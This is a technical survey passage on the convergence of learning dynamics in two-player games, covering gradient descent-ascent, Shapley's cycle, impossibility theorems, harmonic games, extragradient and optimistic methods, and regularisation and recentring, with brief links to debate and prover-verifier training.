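Symplectic gradient adjustment can also stabilise this point. With λ = 1 and equal learning rates, x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate 8x − 5y, so the origin is attracting. But the curvature in x repels while the curvature in y attracts, the mixed case that Balduzzi and colleagues did not analyse.

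### The general theorem

Jin and colleagues proved that as the learning-rate ratio goes to infinity, the points that attract gradient descent-ascent become exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate cases. Fiez and Ratliff showed that a finite ratio is enough. Their theorem applies to a stationary point of a zero-sum game with a twice continuously differentiable objective f, where the matrix of second derivatives of f in y and the matrix version of a − b²/d are both invertible. Such a point attracts gradient descent-ascent at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local minimax point, meaning one that passes the second-derivative test. A strict local Nash equilibrium attracts it at any ratio.

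They also proved the converse, that a point which attracts at equal learning rates without being a strict local minimax point becomes unstable above some finite ratio of y's learning rate to x's. In their two-part example, this happens once y learns more than twice as fast as x. The responding player has to learn faster, so if the result carried over to prover-verifier games in which the verifier leads, it would be a reason to make the prover learn faster.

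*On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (Li, Farnia and colleagues, 2022) gives a worst-case threshold for the ratio in terms of κ, the largest curvature or interaction in the game divided by the follower's smallest curvature. For any κ of at least 2, the paper constructs an objective on which every ratio up to κ fails. Any ratio above κ is enough for local convergence with suitable steps, but training time grows with the ratio, so a value not far above κ is best. In the worked example, the largest second derivative is 3 and the follower's curvature is 1, so κ is 3, the same as the threshold found above.

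Neither result gives a developer a usable number. Fiez and Ratliff's threshold depends on second derivatives at an equilibrium that training has not yet found. κ can be very large for a neural network, because its objective is usually almost flat in some directions. The bound based on κ is also a worst case, and Li and colleagues point out that GANs often train well with similar learning rates for the two players.

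Exactly flat directions are a more basic problem, because they violate the theorem's conditions. The network in the earlier example, which multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, gives the same outputs with weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and infinitely many other pairs. If such a network is the follower, its matrix of second derivatives is not invertible. Fiez and Ratliff say that the conditions hold for almost all smooth games, but neural networks have a particular structure that can make their games exceptions. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) finds that gradient methods can converge to minimax points when the follower's matrix is invertible, but often fail to when it is not.

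### Whether training gets near the point

All these convergence results assume that training starts close to the solution. Fiez and Ratliff acknowledge that the region from which training converges could be arbitrarily small, and that their theorem does not rule out cycles elsewhere. In Daskalakis and Panageas's experiment, 3% of gradient descent-ascent runs and 9.8% of optimistic runs never converged, even though attracting points existed. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes local convergence to a Stackelberg equilibrium as the best one can hope for from gradient descent-ascent in this setting.

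Daskalakis and Panageas proved that a whole run of gradient descent-ascent, started at random and with small enough steps, has zero probability of converging to an unstable point. So if honest debate were an unstable equilibrium, training would almost never converge to it. If it were stable, training would stay there once it got close enough, but it might instead settle at another stable point or never settle.

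## Results for games that are not zero-sum

A game is no longer zero-sum if one player receives a reward or penalty that is not offset in the other player's loss. In some cases, the players' gradients still match those of a zero-sum game. Suppose a penalty p(x) is added to the minimising player's loss and a penalty q(y) to the maximising player's loss, each depending only on that player's own parameters. The losses no longer cancel, but the gradients are the same as in the zero-sum game with objective f(x, y) + p(x) − q(y), because neither player's gradient contains the other's penalty.

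A penalty that depends on both players changes the game. The length penalty in Kenton and colleagues' debates is an example, because the length of a critique depends partly on the solution it criticises. A penalty for departing from a reference policy has the same effect when the model is replying to its opponent's text. In such games, even the average iterate may never reach equilibrium.

### Shapley's cycle

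In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules, each player best-responds in every round to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. In zero-sum games, these averages converge to equilibrium. Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that they can fail to converge in other games once each player has three strategies. In the numerical example, the row player's payoff comes first:

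| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each strategy a third of the time. Suppose they start at row 1 and column 1. The row player is winning and keeps playing row 1, while the column player eventually moves to column 3, which beats row 1. Once column 3 is the most common column in the history, the row player moves to row 3. Play continues through (3, 3), (3, 2), (2, 2) and (2, 1), then returns to (1, 1) and repeats.

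Each run lasts longer than the one before because the players respond to the whole history, and a longer history takes longer to outweigh. In the limit, each run is 1.466 times as long as the last, so a full cycle of six runs takes about 9.9 times as long as the previous cycle. When a run ends, it accounts for about 32% of all rounds played so far, so the averages never settle. In the limit, a player about to switch has spent 59% of the game on its current strategy and 13% on the one it is about to adopt.

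Shapley proved that the cycle occurs in a class of similar games with different payoffs, and that it persists when players alternate moves or time is continuous. Shapley also suggested that fictitious play fails only in games that combine coordination with competition. This game has both, since the players compete over who wins but share an interest in avoiding the three squares where nobody does. The cycle never reaches those squares, so the players together earn one point per round, compared with two-thirds of a point at equilibrium.

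Fictitious play is not gradient descent, but Shapley's game is relevant to other learning rules too. In *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012), Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that under a broad class of rules whose average regret falls to zero, the players' average strategies in this game almost surely approach either the equilibrium or Shapley's cycle. Convergence may be the exception more generally. *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) reports a conjecture that a unique interior equilibrium can be stable under fictitious play only if the game is equivalent to a zero-sum one.

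### Learning without the other player's payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's updates depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Ordinary gradient training is uncoupled because each player differentiates only its own loss, while symplectic gradient adjustment generally isn't, because its correction uses second derivatives of both players' losses.

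In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules that run in continuous time, are deterministic and smooth, and depend only on the current strategies. They proved that no such rule reaches equilibrium in every game, even if every game has only one equilibrium. They also required the equilibrium to be stable under the eigenvalue test, meaning that every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

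One proof uses three players in a ring, each showing heads or tails and wanting to differ from the next player. At equilibrium, everyone shows heads half the time. Player 1's equilibrium probability has to leave player 3 indifferent, so it depends on player 3's payoffs. A small change to those payoffs can move the equilibrium to (0.51, 0.5, 0.5), for example. A rule that converges in the altered game must leave player 1 at rest at that point. But player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest there in the original game.

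Player 1's speed therefore does not change when its own strategy changes slightly, so the corresponding diagonal entry of the Jacobian is zero. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the trace is zero. Since the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, their real parts cannot all be negative, and the equilibrium fails the stability test. Hart and Mas-Colell gave a second example with two players who choose points in a disc, so the result does not depend on having three players.

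The theorem rules out a guarantee of convergence across all games, but it doesn't show that gradient descent fails in any particular game, and gradient descent may still converge in special families of games. In a zero-sum game, for instance, players can work out their opponent's payoffs from their own, so uncoupled players lack no information about payoffs. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use randomness or memory. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium in which no player randomises, whenever one exists. But these procedures search for equilibria in finite games, so they are little help with neural networks.

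### When knowing all the payoffs is not enough

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that rules be uncoupled, so players may know each other's payoffs. They also need not try to improve their own. The theorem covers every continuous, deterministic rule that depends only on the current strategies and stays at an equilibrium once there. It holds in both continuous and discrete time.

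Milionis and colleagues call a rule convergent if some continuous function of the players' strategies keeps falling until play reaches equilibrium and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. They proved that no rule meets this definition in a particular three-by-three game whose equilibria form a closed loop. If such a function existed, play would carry the whole strategy space into a narrow band around the loop. This is impossible because the band has a hole, the strategy space does not, and continuous motion of this kind cannot create one.

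This is a stronger notion of convergence than every path ending at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues discuss a disc in which every interior point moves straight up and slows to a stop at the rim. All paths end on the rim, but no suitable function exists, because it would have to fall along a path from the bottom of the rim to the top while having the same value at both ends. The theorem therefore rules out a more robust kind of convergence, but does not prove that some starting points never lead to equilibrium. The disc lacks this robustness because arbitrarily small disturbances could carry play back down around the rim and send it across again, indefinitely.

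The example is also unusual, since a game with randomly chosen payoffs almost never has a continuum of equilibria. For games without such degeneracies, Milionis and colleagues describe a convergent rule that moves directly toward one chosen equilibrium, but using it requires computing that equilibrium first. Settling for approximate equilibria does not fully avoid the problem, because for a set of games with positive measure, no rule both stays put at every approximate equilibrium and converges to them. An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), gives about 0.09 as the largest tolerance for which its method works, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

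Both theorems concern strategies that are probabilities or points in a bounded set. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) instead considers parameters that can take any value, as network weights can. Letcher calls an algorithm reasonable if it stops only where all players' gradients are zero and almost never converges to a strict maximum, a point from which every player could lower its loss by moving in any direction. If there is only one loss and it grows without limit as the parameters do, gradient descent can meet both conditions and still converge, because such a loss always has a minimum.

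Letcher constructed a two-player game in which both losses grow in this way, but the only point with zero gradients is a strict maximum. A reasonable algorithm must either cycle or send both losses to infinity. Adding a minimum doesn't guarantee convergence, because the region that leads to it can be so small that training almost always misses it. In 1,000 runs with a learning rate of 0.01, every method Letcher tried cycled, including the extragradient and optimistic methods and symplectic gradient adjustment.

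In this game, each player's loss consists of a term in its own parameter and a zero-sum interaction. Its gradients are therefore those of a zero-sum game, so the cycling does not require general-sum incentives. Letcher also gives a zero-sum example that is easier to follow:

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

Under gradient flow, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2(x² + y² − x⁴ − y⁴). This rate is positive at any distance between 0 and 1 and negative at any distance above √2, so the players end up circling in the ring between distances 1 and √2, which contains no stationary point. Letcher proved that all the methods in the study almost surely fail to converge in this game when their step sizes are small enough, but left open whether GANs and other large systems behave this way.

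### What low regret guarantees

In any finite game, zero-sum or not, if both players' average regret falls to zero, the frequencies with which they play each pair of strategies approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over pairs of strategies from which neither player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the other player's behaviour stayed the same. When the distribution is the observed frequencies of play, this condition means that neither player has any regret.

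In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average strategy in such a distribution forms part of a Nash equilibrium, which is why the averages converge in these games. In other games, the distribution can be far from any Nash equilibrium. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk give an example with strategies A and B and an inferior copy of each, A⁻ and B⁻. Both players earn 1 if their letters match and 0 otherwise, and a player who uses an inferior copy loses 0.4, so A is always better than A⁻, and B than B⁻.

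Suppose both players use A⁻ in odd rounds and B⁻ in even rounds. Each earns 0.6 per round. Always playing A would earn 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5, and no other fixed strategy does better, so neither player has any regret. But in every round each player could gain 0.4 by playing A instead of A⁻, or B instead of B⁻, so exploitability is 0.8. Averaging the strategies does not reduce it, because if each player independently mixed A⁻ and B⁻ equally, each would earn 0.1, while a best response would earn 0.5, and exploitability would again be 0.8.

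The guarantee does not rule out this problem because it compares the players' results only with fixed strategies, and any fixed strategy would lose the benefit of alternating together. Some learning rules can do better than the general guarantee. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk proved that the rules in their class stop using any strategy that is always worse than another, which low regret alone does not ensure.

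### Potential games and harmonic games

A potential game has a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. Small gradient steps climb this function, as in ordinary training, though they can still stop at a poor local maximum. Any game in which both players receive the same payoff is a potential game. The prover and verifier in Anil and colleagues' game are close to this case when the correct answer is yes.

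Harmonic games model conflicting interests between players. *No-regret learning in harmonic games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2024) defines them by assigning a positive weight to every strategy of every player. For each combination of strategies, each player would gain or lose some amount by switching alone to each alternative. The game is harmonic if some choice of weights makes the weighted sum of these changes zero for every combination. In matching pennies, equal weights work because the loser would always gain two points by switching and the winner would always lose two.

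Every two-player zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium is harmonic, but harmonic games can also have more players and payoffs that do not sum to a constant. Legacci and colleagues explain that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. Shapley's game is a mixture of the two. It is not a potential game because its best responses form a cycle. It is not harmonic because at row 1 and column 2 both players could gain by switching and neither could lose, so no positive weights make the changes cancel. This fits Shapley's view that the failure to converge needs both coordination and competition.

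Legacci and colleagues proved that the continuous-time learning rules that are recurrent in zero-sum games are also recurrent in every harmonic game. Adding a look-ahead step, as in the optimistic and extragradient methods, makes the last iterate converge to the set of Nash equilibria from any starting point. Each player's total regret also stays below a constant, however long play continues. Legacci and colleagues conjectured that convergence is fast but did not prove a rate.

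A proof followed when Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* that the distance to equilibrium shrinks geometrically. If D(t) is a suitable measure of the distance after t steps, their bound is

D(t + 1) ≤ 2κ · D(0) · exp(−γη²t)

Here η is the step size, κ measures how unequal the players' total weights are, and γ is a positive constant that depends on the game, the learning rule and the starting point. The result covers both optimistic and extragradient learning, including in games with several equilibria. Without look-ahead, the same rules move away from interior equilibria at a geometric rate, at least in harmonic games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions.

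The theorem requires players to start with every strategy in use and to receive the exact expected loss of each one. The penalty in the learning rule must become infinitely steep as any probability approaches zero. The entropy penalty used in multiplicative weights meets this condition, but the squared penalty used in ordinary projected gradient steps does not. The penalty must also satisfy two technical conditions on its curvature, and the equilibria that play can reach must not be degenerate. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that this last condition holds whenever payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, as they are in every two-player game.

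The step size must be at most 1/880, and smaller still for most games. At 1/880, the bound takes about 774,000/γ steps to fall by a factor of e (about 2.7). Actual convergence may be much faster than this worst-case bound, but the theorem does not give developers a practical estimate of training time.

The harmonic condition is an exact equality, which is a more serious obstacle for adversarial training. In games with more than a few strategies, adding a small penalty will usually violate the condition, and the convergence theorem then no longer applies.

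## Convergence proofs for extragradient and optimistic methods

Simultaneous gradient steps spiral outward on f = xy because each step uses the gradient at the point where it starts. If each step instead used the gradient at the point where it ends, the players would spiral inward. The extragradient and optimistic methods approximate this update with little computation. In convex-concave games, their last iterates provably converge to equilibrium, although the speed depends heavily on the game.

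### A step that uses the gradient at its destination

The proximal point method defines the new point by equations in which the new point appears on both sides:

new x = x − h · ∂f/∂x, measured at (new x, new y)

new y = y + h · ∂f/∂y, measured at (new x, new y)

On f = xy, the updates become new x = x − h · (new y) and new y = y + h · (new x). Solving for the old point gives x = new x + h · (new y) and y = new y − h · (new x). Squaring and adding these two equations shows that each step divides the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + h², the same factor by which a simultaneous gradient step multiplies it. The iterates converge for any positive h, and they converge faster when h is larger.

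For most objectives, no formula gives the new point in the proximal point method. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, describe it as the equilibrium of a modified game in which each player is also penalized for moving away from its old position. Finding it exactly would mean solving a new game at every step, which takes too much computation for neural networks. They therefore use the proximal point method as a benchmark for methods that need less computation.

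### The extragradient and optimistic updates

Korpelevich introduced the extragradient method in 1976. Both players take a trial step, measure their gradients at the trial point, then go back and apply those gradients from where they started:

trial x = x − h · ∂f/∂x, measured at (x, y)

trial y = y + h · ∂f/∂y, measured at (x, y)

new x = x − h · ∂f/∂x, measured at (trial x, trial y)

new y = y + h · ∂f/∂y, measured at (trial x, trial y)

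On f = xy, the trial point is (x − hy, y + hx), so the new point is ((1 − h²)x − hy, (1 − h²)y + hx). Squaring and adding gives

(1 − h²)² + h² = 1 − h² + h⁴

as the factor that multiplies the squared distance. It is below one for any h between 0 and 1. With h = 0.1 the factor is 0.9901, and the distance falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps and about 0.007 in 1,000. Simultaneous steps of the same size increase it 145 times over the longer run.

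The extra term, −h²(x, y), points toward the equilibrium at the origin. A gradient step on xy is perpendicular to the line from the current point to the origin. Moving to the trial point changes the gradient step by a vector rotated another right angle, which therefore points inward. Symplectic gradient adjustment with λ = h adds the same correction on xy but needs second derivatives, whereas extragradient gets the correction from gradients at two points.

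The price is two gradient computations per step. Popov's optimistic method, published in 1980, needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient:

new x = x − 2h · (current ∂f/∂x) + h · (previous ∂f/∂x)

new y = y + 2h · (current ∂f/∂y) − h · (previous ∂f/∂y)

The optimistic method takes an ordinary step plus h times the latest change in the gradient, assuming the next change will be similar. On xy with h = 0.1, if the first step is an ordinary one, the distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps and 0.006 in 1,000, almost exactly as with extragradient. The optimistic method requires smaller steps than extragradient, converging on xy only if h is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. But at its best step size, ½, the distance eventually shrinks by about 29% per step, compared with 13% for extragradient at its best, and extragradient needs twice as many gradient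 computations per step.

Mokhtari and colleagues proved that, for smooth objectives, both methods match the proximal point step through terms in h², where h is the step size. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent matches it only through terms in h. For the objective xy, the missing h² term is the one that pulls the iterates toward the equilibrium.

In *Training GANs with Optimism*, Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017) applied the optimistic method to generative adversarial networks. In their simplest example, the data come from a normal distribution with unknown mean v, the generator shifts random noise by θ, and the discriminator scores a sample by its inner product with a weight vector w. The objective is w · (v − θ), which is the xy game with its equilibrium moved to θ = v and w = 0. Gradient descent cycled around this equilibrium, while the optimistic method converged to it. Momentum,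 a gradient penalty and extra discriminator updates made the cycle smaller but did not remove it.

Their theorem covered bilinear games, in which f is a matrix product of the two players' vectors, and guaranteed convergence to a neighbourhood of equilibrium. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthened this for square matrices of full rank, proving that the last iterate approaches equilibrium exponentially fast with a step size that need not shrink as the required accuracy rises. Popov had proved a more general result decades earlier, showing convergence for all smooth convex-concave problems, but few later researchers knew of the proof, as Orabona (2026) points out in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update*.

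### Why the last iterate converges

The proofs combine the two players' gradients into one vector, F = (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y), so that gradient descent-ascent moves in the direction −F. They assume that F is monotone, meaning that if two copies of the game start at different points and take infinitesimal gradient steps, the distance between them never grows. For a zero-sum game, F is monotone exactly when f is convex-concave. The proofs also assume that f is smooth, meaning that F changes by at most a constant L times the distance moved.

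Under these assumptions, the gradient at the trial point never points the players away from an equilibrium. Each extragradient step therefore reduces the squared distance to equilibrium by at least 1 − h²L² times the squared length of the trial step. If the players start at distance D, the total reduction can't exceed D². The squared lengths of all the trial steps therefore sum to at most D²/(1 − h²L²), however long training lasts. Since the length of a trial step is h times the size of F, at least one of the first T points must have a squared gradient norm of at most

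D² / (h²(1 − h²L²)T)

This bounds the best point visited, but not necessarily the last. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020), in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate*, extended the bound to the last iterate by showing that the gradient can't grow much after that point. Their proof also required the second derivatives of f to change smoothly, which they thought was probably necessary. Gorbunov, Loizou and Gidel (2021), in *Extragradient Method*, showed that it isn't necessary.

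### What the rates measure

Published rates for these methods can look inconsistent because they use different measures. Some are for the gap, which is exploitability with a limit on how far players may deviate. Without the limit, the gap on xy would be infinite everywhere except at the equilibrium. Other rates are for the squared norm of F. In a convex-concave game the gap is at most proportional to the unsquared norm, so a rate of 1/T for the squared norm implies 1/√T for the gap.

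| Iterate | Game | Measure | Size after T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Smooth, convex-concave | Gap | Proportional to 1/T |
| Last | Smooth, convex-concave | Gap | Proportional to 1/√T |
| Last | Smooth, convex-concave, no constraints | Squared gradient norm | Proportional to 1/T |
| Last | Bilinear, full rank, no constraints | Squared distance to equilibrium | Shrinks geometrically |

The first three rows list worst-case rates for both methods. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (2019) derives the average-iterate rate by treating each method as a proximal point method with a small error. Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis proved the 1/√T rate for the gap at the optimistic method's last iterate in *Tight last-iterate convergence rates for no-regret learning in multi-player games* (2020), again assuming smooth second derivatives. They also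 showed that this worst-case rate is the best possible for a broad class of methods that repeat the same kind of update.

The choice of measure matters when checking a training run. Gorbunov and colleagues prefer the gradient norm to the gap because it is easier to estimate. Sohrabi, You and colleagues call it the de facto measure for neural networks in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026). But a small gradient is evidence of a small gap only in a convex-concave game.

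### Why the average can be faster than the last iterate

The lower bound for extragradient uses f = νxy, where ν is a small positive number. The interaction is weaker than in xy, so the players rotate and move inward more slowly. Each step multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by about 1 − h²ν². If ν = 1/(h√T), the distance after T steps is still about 61% of its initial value. The gap is roughly νD times the distance, so it is proportional to 1/√T.

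With h = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the hard game has ν = 0.1. Starting at distance 1 and allowing deviations up to that distance, the last iterate has a gap of between 0.06 and 0.09, while the average trial point has a gap below 0.0023. As with simultaneous steps, the average's distance from equilibrium depends only on where the run starts and ends. For the average trial point, it is the distance between those two points divided by hνT. Weak interaction therefore multiplies the average's error by 1/ν, but it also multiplies the gap that a given error produces by ν, so the two effects cancel.

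The worst ν depends on the length of the run, so the lower bound does not mean that the last iterate converges slowly on any fixed game. On the game with ν = 0.1, the distance falls by the same proportion throughout training. Golowich and colleagues showed that decreasing the step size over time can't improve the worst-case rate for the last iterate of extragradient.

The guaranteed rates can also be very pessimistic. With L = 1, D = 1 and the largest step size allowed, 1/30, one upper bound for extragradient guarantees a gap of 0.1 only after 720,000 steps. On xy, about 4,800 steps of that size are enough. Methods that add anchoring have a better worst-case rate, with the squared gradient norm shrinking in proportion to 1/T².

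### Geometric convergence in bilinear games

A change of coordinates turns a bilinear game with a full-rank square matrix into separate xy games with different strengths. The strongest game limits the step size, and the weakest determines how long convergence takes. Mokhtari and colleagues proved that the number of steps is at most proportional to κ · log(1/ε), where ε is the target squared distance and κ is the squared ratio of the largest strength to the smallest.

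For example, with strengths of 1 and 0.1, κ is 100. At the extragradient step size in their theorem, about 0.35, the distance to equilibrium shrinks tenfold in about 40 steps for the strong part of the game and about 3,700 steps for the weak part. Both methods also converge geometrically if f has curvature bounded away from zero in each player's own variable, but so does ordinary gradient descent-ascent with small enough steps.

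Constraints complicate the analysis because an equilibrium may lie on the boundary, as it can when players choose probabilities. The gradient need not be zero there, since the constraint stops the player from moving further. In *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022) proved the 1/√T rate for the gap under any convex constraints. They measured progress by the part of the gradient that the constraints do not block, which never increases under extragradient. Their original proof of this used a computer-discovered identity in 27 variables.

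They chose this measure partly because the gap itself can rise during successful training. In matching pennies, for example, an extragradient step with a learning rate of 0.05 moves the players from heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.884 and 0.42. Their distance from equilibrium falls from 0.400 to 0.392, but the gap rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. Over 100 steps the gap falls to at most 0.16, so a brief rise is not evidence that training is failing.

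Cai and colleagues also describe a 2021 result by Wei and others that the optimistic method converges at a geometric rate in bilinear games whose constraints have flat sides, including the important case of games over probabilities. Each step shrinks the error by a fixed proportion, but this proportion depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to zero. The geometric rate may overtake the 1/√T bound only after a number of steps exponential in the number of dimensions.

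### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The optimistic idea also works with multiplicative weights. The player uses twice each option's latest payoff minus the previous one, instead of the latest payoff alone. This stops the drift towards the boundary, and the last iterate converges if the step size ε is small enough, though it can take extremely long.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (2024) covers a broad family of learning rules that are slow to forget past payoffs. It proves that for any small δ, there is a game with two options per player in which exploitability under these rules remains above a constant, independent of δ, even after 1/δ rounds. So for these rules, no bound based only on the number of options can guarantee low exploitability within a given time. The family does not include the optimistic gradient method, whose 1/√T guarantee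 still holds.

An example with two options shows the cause. Suppose one option earns 0.1 less than the other for 10,000 rounds and then 0.1 more. With ε = 0.1, multiplicative weights reduces that option's relative probability by a factor of e¹⁰⁰ during the bad period, then needs another 10,000 rounds to make the two options equally likely. The optimistic correction goes back only one round, so it hardly changes this. Under a projected gradient method with the same step size, the option's probability would have stopped at zero, and further losses would have had no effect. Once the option improved, its probability would reach ½ in about 100 rounds.

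Orabona proved that optimistic multiplicative weights converges in every smooth convex-concave game where players choose probabilities over options, provided the step size is below 1/(3L) and every option starts with a positive probability. Earlier global proofs covered only zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium. A general proof was difficult because multiplicative weights can slow down either near an equilibrium or when an option's probability is near zero. Orabona's proof rules out stalling at a false solution on the boundary. Near such a point, some option with near-zero probability would earn more than the options being played, so its probability would grow by at least a fixed factor each round and eventually move play away. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro proved this part of the argument.

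The theorem gives no rate, so it allows arbitrarily slow convergence. The geometric rate that Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved for harmonic games allows this too, because its constant depends on the game and the starting point.

Regret matching, a method used in superhuman poker programs, does not require choosing a step size. Each player records how much more each option would have earned, resets negative totals to zero, and plays options in proportion to the resulting totals. The larger the totals, the less a new round changes the strategy. In *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, Li and Huang (2026) studied a version that also uses the last payoffs to predict the next. They proved that the totals stop growing and that the last iterate converges geometrically if the resulting effective step size is small enough. The threshold is 1/√3 for simultaneous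 updates, the same as for the optimistic method on xy, and 2/3 for alternating updates.

In tests on 240 random matrix games, the predicted rates matched the measured ones. Without tuning, the method's typical convergence rate was 0.72 times that of a hand-tuned optimistic gradient method. The rate applies only if every option a player leaves unused at equilibrium is strictly worse for that player than the options they use.

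### What fails without convex-concave structure

The general guarantees above require a convex-concave objective, smoothness, a suitably small step size and exact gradients. Noise alone can stop both methods from converging, even on simple convex-concave games. Neural networks usually violate the convexity assumption as well, and then even exact gradients can lead to the wrong place. Consider

f(x, y) = xy − 0.01x² + 0.01y²

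where x is again chosen to minimise f and y to maximise it. The origin is the only point where both gradients are zero, but either player would gain by moving away from it in any direction.

Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 move away from the origin. Extragradient steps of the same size converge to it, reducing the distance to about 5% of its starting value in 1,000 steps, and the optimistic method behaves similarly. Looking ahead pulls the players towards the centre of the rotation, whether or not the centre is an equilibrium. With a step size of 0.01, this pull is too weak to overcome the outward curvature, and extragradient moves away from the origin, increasing the distance by a factor of about 4.5 in 10,000 steps. Extragradient can therefore converge to a non-equilibrium or diverge on the same game, depending on the step size.

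Letcher's examples show a third possibility, in which both methods keep cycling. If a developer switches to extragradient and the parameters settle, that is evidence that extragradient has suppressed the rotation. The developer would still need to test whether either player could gain by changing its strategy.

Convexity is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves convergence for a wider class of "coherent" games, in which, broadly, gradient steps never point away from the solution. In one example, adding a smooth bump to a bilinear game makes it non-monotone, and ordinary steps spiral outward while optimistic steps converge. The game with the false solution at the origin fails the condition because every gradient step in that game points slightly outward. Checking the condition for a pair of neural networks would require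 knowing the solution in advance and comparing it with the gradients everywhere training might go.

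## Convergence proofs with regularisation, anchoring and noisy gradients

Extragradient and optimistic methods change how the players update their parameters but leave the game unchanged. Other methods pull each player towards a chosen point, usually through regularisation, which adds a penalty to the player's loss. Ordinary gradient steps can then converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than the original, so much of the theory is about removing the resulting error.

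### A penalty for each player

Suppose each player in the game f = xy pays a penalty for its distance from a centre (x₀, y₀). With c as the strength of the penalty, the objective becomes

xy + (c/2)(x − x₀)² − (c/2)(y − y₀)²

and a simultaneous gradient step of size h becomes

new x = x − h(y + c(x − x₀))

new y = y + h(x − c(y − y₀))

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the new game's equilibrium by (1 − hc)² + h². This factor is below one when h is less than 2c/(1 + c²). It is smallest, at 1/(1 + c²), when h is half that limit.

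The new equilibrium lies between the centre and the original one. Its distance from (0, 0) is c/√(1 + c²) times the centre's distance, so a weaker penalty causes a smaller error but slows training:

| Penalty strength c | Step size limit | Steps to get ten times closer to the new equilibrium, at the best step size | New equilibrium's distance from (0, 0), relative to the centre's |
|---|---|---|---|
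| 1 | 1 | 7 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 460 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 46,000 | 1% |

Shrinking c during training removes the error, but requires shrinking the step size too. Keeping c fixed and repeatedly moving the centre to the latest solution also removes it. With c = 0.1, each move brings the solution about ten times closer to (0, 0), so three moves reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If the players solve each penalised game exactly, the second method is the proximal point method with step size 1/c.

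In the game xy − 0.01x² + 0.01y², the origin is a false solution because either player would gain by leaving it, but recentring can converge there, as extragradient can. A penalty with c = 0.1 outweighs the incentive to leave, so each move of the centre brings (x, y) about ten times closer to the origin, as in the game xy.

### Recentring in games over probabilities

Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, developed the recentring argument for games with hidden information, such as poker. Their penalty is c times the logarithm of the ratio of a player's probability of choosing an option to a reference policy's probability of choosing it. The penalty is subtracted from the player's reward and added to the opponent's, so the game stays zero-sum.

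Without the penalty, continuous-time "follow the regularised leader" is recurrent in these games when the equilibrium uses every option. With the penalty, play converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, and that equilibrium becomes the next reference policy. Perolat and colleagues tracked progress using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. They proved that each recentring reduces the divergence between the original equilibrium and the current solution by at least the divergence between the new solution and the previous one. Progress can therefore stop only when the solution equals its own reference policy. The penalty then has no effect on small changes, so the solution is an equilibrium of the original game.

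*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this on matching pennies. The reference policies show heads 99.9% of the time, and c is 0.2. In the solution to the first game, the matcher shows heads 89.6% of the time and the mismatcher 26.3%, which lowers exploitability from about 2 to 1.27. Solving the next two games lowers it to about 0.28 and then 0.05.

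### Magnetic mirror descent

Recentring requires a way to solve each penalised game. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, proposed magnetic mirror descent, in which each player chooses the policy that maximises

expected payoff − c · KL(policy, magnet) − (1/h) · KL(policy, current policy)

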